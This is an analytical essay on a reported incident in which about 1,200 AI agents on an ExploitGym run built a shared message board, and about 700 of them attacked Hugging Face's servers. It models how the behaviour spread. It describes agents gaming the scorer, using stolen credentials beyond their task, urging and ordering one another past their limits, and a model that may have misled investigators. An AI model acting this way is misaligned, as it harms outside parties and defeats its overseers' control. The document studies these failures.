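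On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a storage system it shared with other agents. Some of them answered, and the storage system became a message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task without solving it. They believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the code, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. Some agents hoped to learn about the scorer from data stored at Hugging Face, and on 11 July one of them found a way into its servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. About 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

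### Who reached the board

OpenAI kept the exact number of agents it launched confidential. The table assumes 20,000, which is at the low end of "tens of thousands".

| Group | Agents | Share that took part in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | 20,000 (assumed) | 3.5% |
| Agents that used the board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

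A forecaster who expected every agent to behave like the 533 would predict at least 18,000 attackers, about 26 times too many. Applying the overall rate of 3.5% to the 533 would predict that about 19 of them joined, when at least 480 did. Both errors come from ignoring which agents had reached the board.

An agent's task made a large difference. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. (The creators' figure may be higher because agents can sometimes get a correct code by cheating on an impossible task.) Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as a task that had been solved.

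This allows a rough comparison with epidemics. If OpenAI spread its agents evenly over the tasks, and discussion on the board reflects who was there, the difference between solved and unsolved tasks alone gives exposure a coefficient of variation of about 1.7. That is somewhat above the usual range for people's social contacts.

Agents also differed in how long OpenAI allowed them to reason, and those allowed to reason for longer were more likely to end up on the board. An agent with an easy task could finish and stop, while one with an impossible task and several days to work on it had a reason to look around and time to do it. Timing mattered as well, because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, when the board was already busy.

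These differences came from the agents' circumstances, since their weights were nearly always the same. The differences also lasted, because each agent kept its task for its whole run. Exposure therefore varied among these copies much as it does among people, with some at high risk throughout and most at very low risk.

### Who joined the attack

Once agents were on the board, their behaviour was much more alike. Over 90% of the 533 joined the attack, although some may have taken part only briefly. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused entirely after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious. A second agent kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart any of Hugging Face's machines. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

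The two models may have differed in how readily they joined the attack. OpenAI found 1,196 transcripts by searching for the board's address, and 122 of them (about 10%) came from GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol agents made up only about 5% of the attackers. By these figures, roughly 30% of the Sol agents on the board took part, compared with about 60% of the research model's agents. This is only weak evidence that the difference in weights mattered, because the percentages are rounded and the two groups may have had different budgets or run at different times.

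After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks systems outside its assigned task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. Adoption on the board may have been nearly uniform because the agents there had similar contexts, with an unsolvable task, plenty of time and the same kind of instructions.

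The agents' willingness to join also changed over time. Working credentials for Hugging Face had been on the board since the morning of 10 July, but early the next day only about 20% of agents were taking part. Then one agent showed that it could read files on the company's servers. Another reproduced the method and posted it, and participation rose to over 90% within hours. About 100 agents joined in the busiest hour. An epidemic model with one fixed chance of adoption per contact can't describe this, because the same agents on the same board went from mostly staying out to nearly all joining.

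Influence on the board was also uneven. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and other agents passed its work on. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received an assignment that traced back to it. This resembles superspreading, although the coordinator was not one of the main organisers of the attack. By 11 July, its share of assignments had fallen to about 5% and other agents had taken over, so a monitor that had identified the most influential agent on 9 July would have been watching the wrong one.

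Agents that joined the attack could still reject other kinds of misconduct. In one exchange between two agents that were probably both involved, the first considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for permission. The second objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. An epidemic model has a single infected state, so it can't represent an agent that takes up one kind of misconduct but rejects another.

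### Would they have joined anyway?

The 90% figure covers agents most of which reached the board by looking for ways to cheat. Suppose one agent in 15 will attack anything that might help it, and only those agents search hard enough to find the board. Nearly every agent on the board will then join an attack, even though most other agents would refuse if they read the same messages.

Counting only agents that had been on the board for at least four hours makes this problem worse, because an agent that disapproved of what it read and left would not be among the 533. At most about a third of the other board users joined the attack. Some of those that didn't join had probably stopped running before it began, so their share isn't a fair estimate of how many would have refused.

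However, selection works differently for copies than for people. A person who seeks out a gang may have an unusual character, but an agent that sought out the board usually had an unusual task, and another copy with the same task and budget might well have done the same. The 90% figure could therefore be a reasonable forecast for copies stuck on impossible tasks but a very poor one for copies in general.

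OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate with other agents in some settings, and Wijk and colleagues note that the agents may also have treated messages on the board as instructions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists agents adopting goals from one another as one of four patterns that contributed to the incident. In the example it gives, an agent was going to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused when it recognised that its task didn't cover this. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

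Obedience is a form of influence between copies, but it doesn't spread like a disease. If most agents were following a few organisers, stopping those organisers would have ended the attack, whereas a behaviour that agents copy from one another can continue after the organisers stop. Early on 12 July, all eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the main organisers stopped running, and activity fell sharply. But a large share of the other agents stopped at the same time, probably because an outside process shut them down, so the fall in activity doesn't show whether they depended on the organisers.

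A shared incentive could also have produced the same pattern without contagion. Wijk and colleagues used AI to label the reasons found in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or other agents' attempts | 89 |
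| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Replace or restart the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Almost every agent had its own reason to want information about the scorer, but the mistaken belief behind that reason came from a common source, the published ExploitGym paper. When one agent got into Hugging Face's servers, the attack looked more useful to every agent on the board. Copies with the same weights and the same problem could then have made the same decision separately, much as in a common-cause failure.

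The timing supports this explanation. If the example of other agents had been enough, more agents should have joined on 10 July, when some were already trying to get into Hugging Face's private datasets. Most joined only after the attack worked. A slow-starting contagion could look similar, but the sharp rise came right after that success.

Earlier events also show that agents could develop these behaviors without copying one another. Agents had built a message board in the same storage system before July, and OpenAI erased the board when it replaced the system on 6 July. Agents were leaving messages again within about two days of the restart. The founder of the main board did not know that other agents had set up a different one about five hours earlier. In May, agents in training runs had also used Hugging Face credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI traces the improvised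 communication partly to training, in which agents had sometimes benefited from it.

A smaller development on the board shows how easily an observer could confuse copying with separate invention. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. The first clear case of copying came later, when an agent looked at another's mailbox and decided to follow the convention. On a chart of mailboxes over time, this would look like a steady spread from the first one, and only the agents' written reasoning indicates that the first two were unrelated.

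A shared incentive doesn't explain everything, though. To get into Hugging Face, most agents relied on methods that others had posted. Agents also pressured one another. One agent with a large budget left hesitated to end its run early for an experiment that would help the others, but agreed after they urged it to. It had concluded that its own chance of success might already be close to zero, so it may have given up little, but it would have had no reason to end its run early if it had been working alone.

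One agent's reasoning combined two of these explanations: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The full record also fits a mixture. The agents' tendency to cheat seems to have come mainly from their training and their impossible tasks, while the board gave them the means and some pressure. If so, closing the board early would probably have prevented most of the attack, but hundreds of agents would still have been looking for other ways to cheat.

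### Missing comparisons

Measuring how much the board changed behaviour requires a comparison with agents that had the same tasks and budgets but never found it. Wijk and colleagues couldn't make this comparison, because OpenAI had selected nearly all of the transcripts by looking for agents that had used the board. If half of the agents without the board had also tried to break into outside companies, the board would explain much less of the behaviour than if none had.

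An experiment could separate the explanations better. Researchers could give copies the same impossible tasks in an isolated replica of the environment and randomly assign them to three conditions. Some would get no extra information, some would get the working method as a plain technical note, and some would find it on a board where many other agents were using it. If the note alone led 90% of the copies that received it to attack, the other agents' example would have added little.

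The number of agents launched from each model is also missing, so nobody can tell whether copies of the research model were more likely than copies of Sol to find the board or were only more numerous. The overall total also doesn't show how many agents had both impossible tasks and large budgets, the group whose exposure matters most.

An analyst can't estimate a reproduction number from the records either. The estimate depends on who infected whom, and a post on a board can reach hundreds of readers at once. If the analyst credits every attacker to the agent that first got in, that agent infected about 700 others and the rest infected nobody. If the analyst instead credits each attacker to the agent that wrote the last message it read before joining, the same attack becomes a set of chains with many spreaders. The Tencent model has the same problem because it needs a probability of adoption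 for each contact.

Growth in the number of agents on the board isn't a good substitute. Fifty-three agents had posted within three hours of the first message and 76 within six, but much of the later growth came from new agents that OpenAI launched. The attack ended because many runs stopped early on 12 July and Hugging Face shut out the remaining attackers the next day, not because it ran out of willing agents. The 700 is therefore not a final size in the epidemiological sense, and the attack might have grown if the runs had continued.

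### How far to trust the figures

The evidence is unusually detailed. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts. They traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages from the board to an agent in their collection or to a script that such an agent had written. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, but all the alterations the investigators found were obvious tests.

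The definition of taking part was broad, covering both attacks on Hugging Face and preparatory work such as searching for exposed credentials. An agent that spent a few minutes on preparation could count the same as one that spent a day inside the company's systems, which makes the agents look more alike than they were.

The order of events is uncertain in places. The transcripts didn't record times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had checked the clock. In tests, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to show that hundreds of agents joined on 11 July, but not always accurate enough to show which of two agents influenced the other.

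OpenAI also decided which dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the published version. The investigators say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report leaves out the exact prompt it gave the agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made clear that agents should use only the intended flaw. But a prompt that nearly every agent shared could still have influenced how they all behaved, and outside researchers can't test that without the exact wording.

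The largest weakness is that AI did most of the analysis. The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read and classify them. Those copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only partly check. One copy overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also didn't have time to carefully examine the classification of the 100 agents' motives.

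Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Even an honest copy might miss a bad assumption that it shared with those agents.
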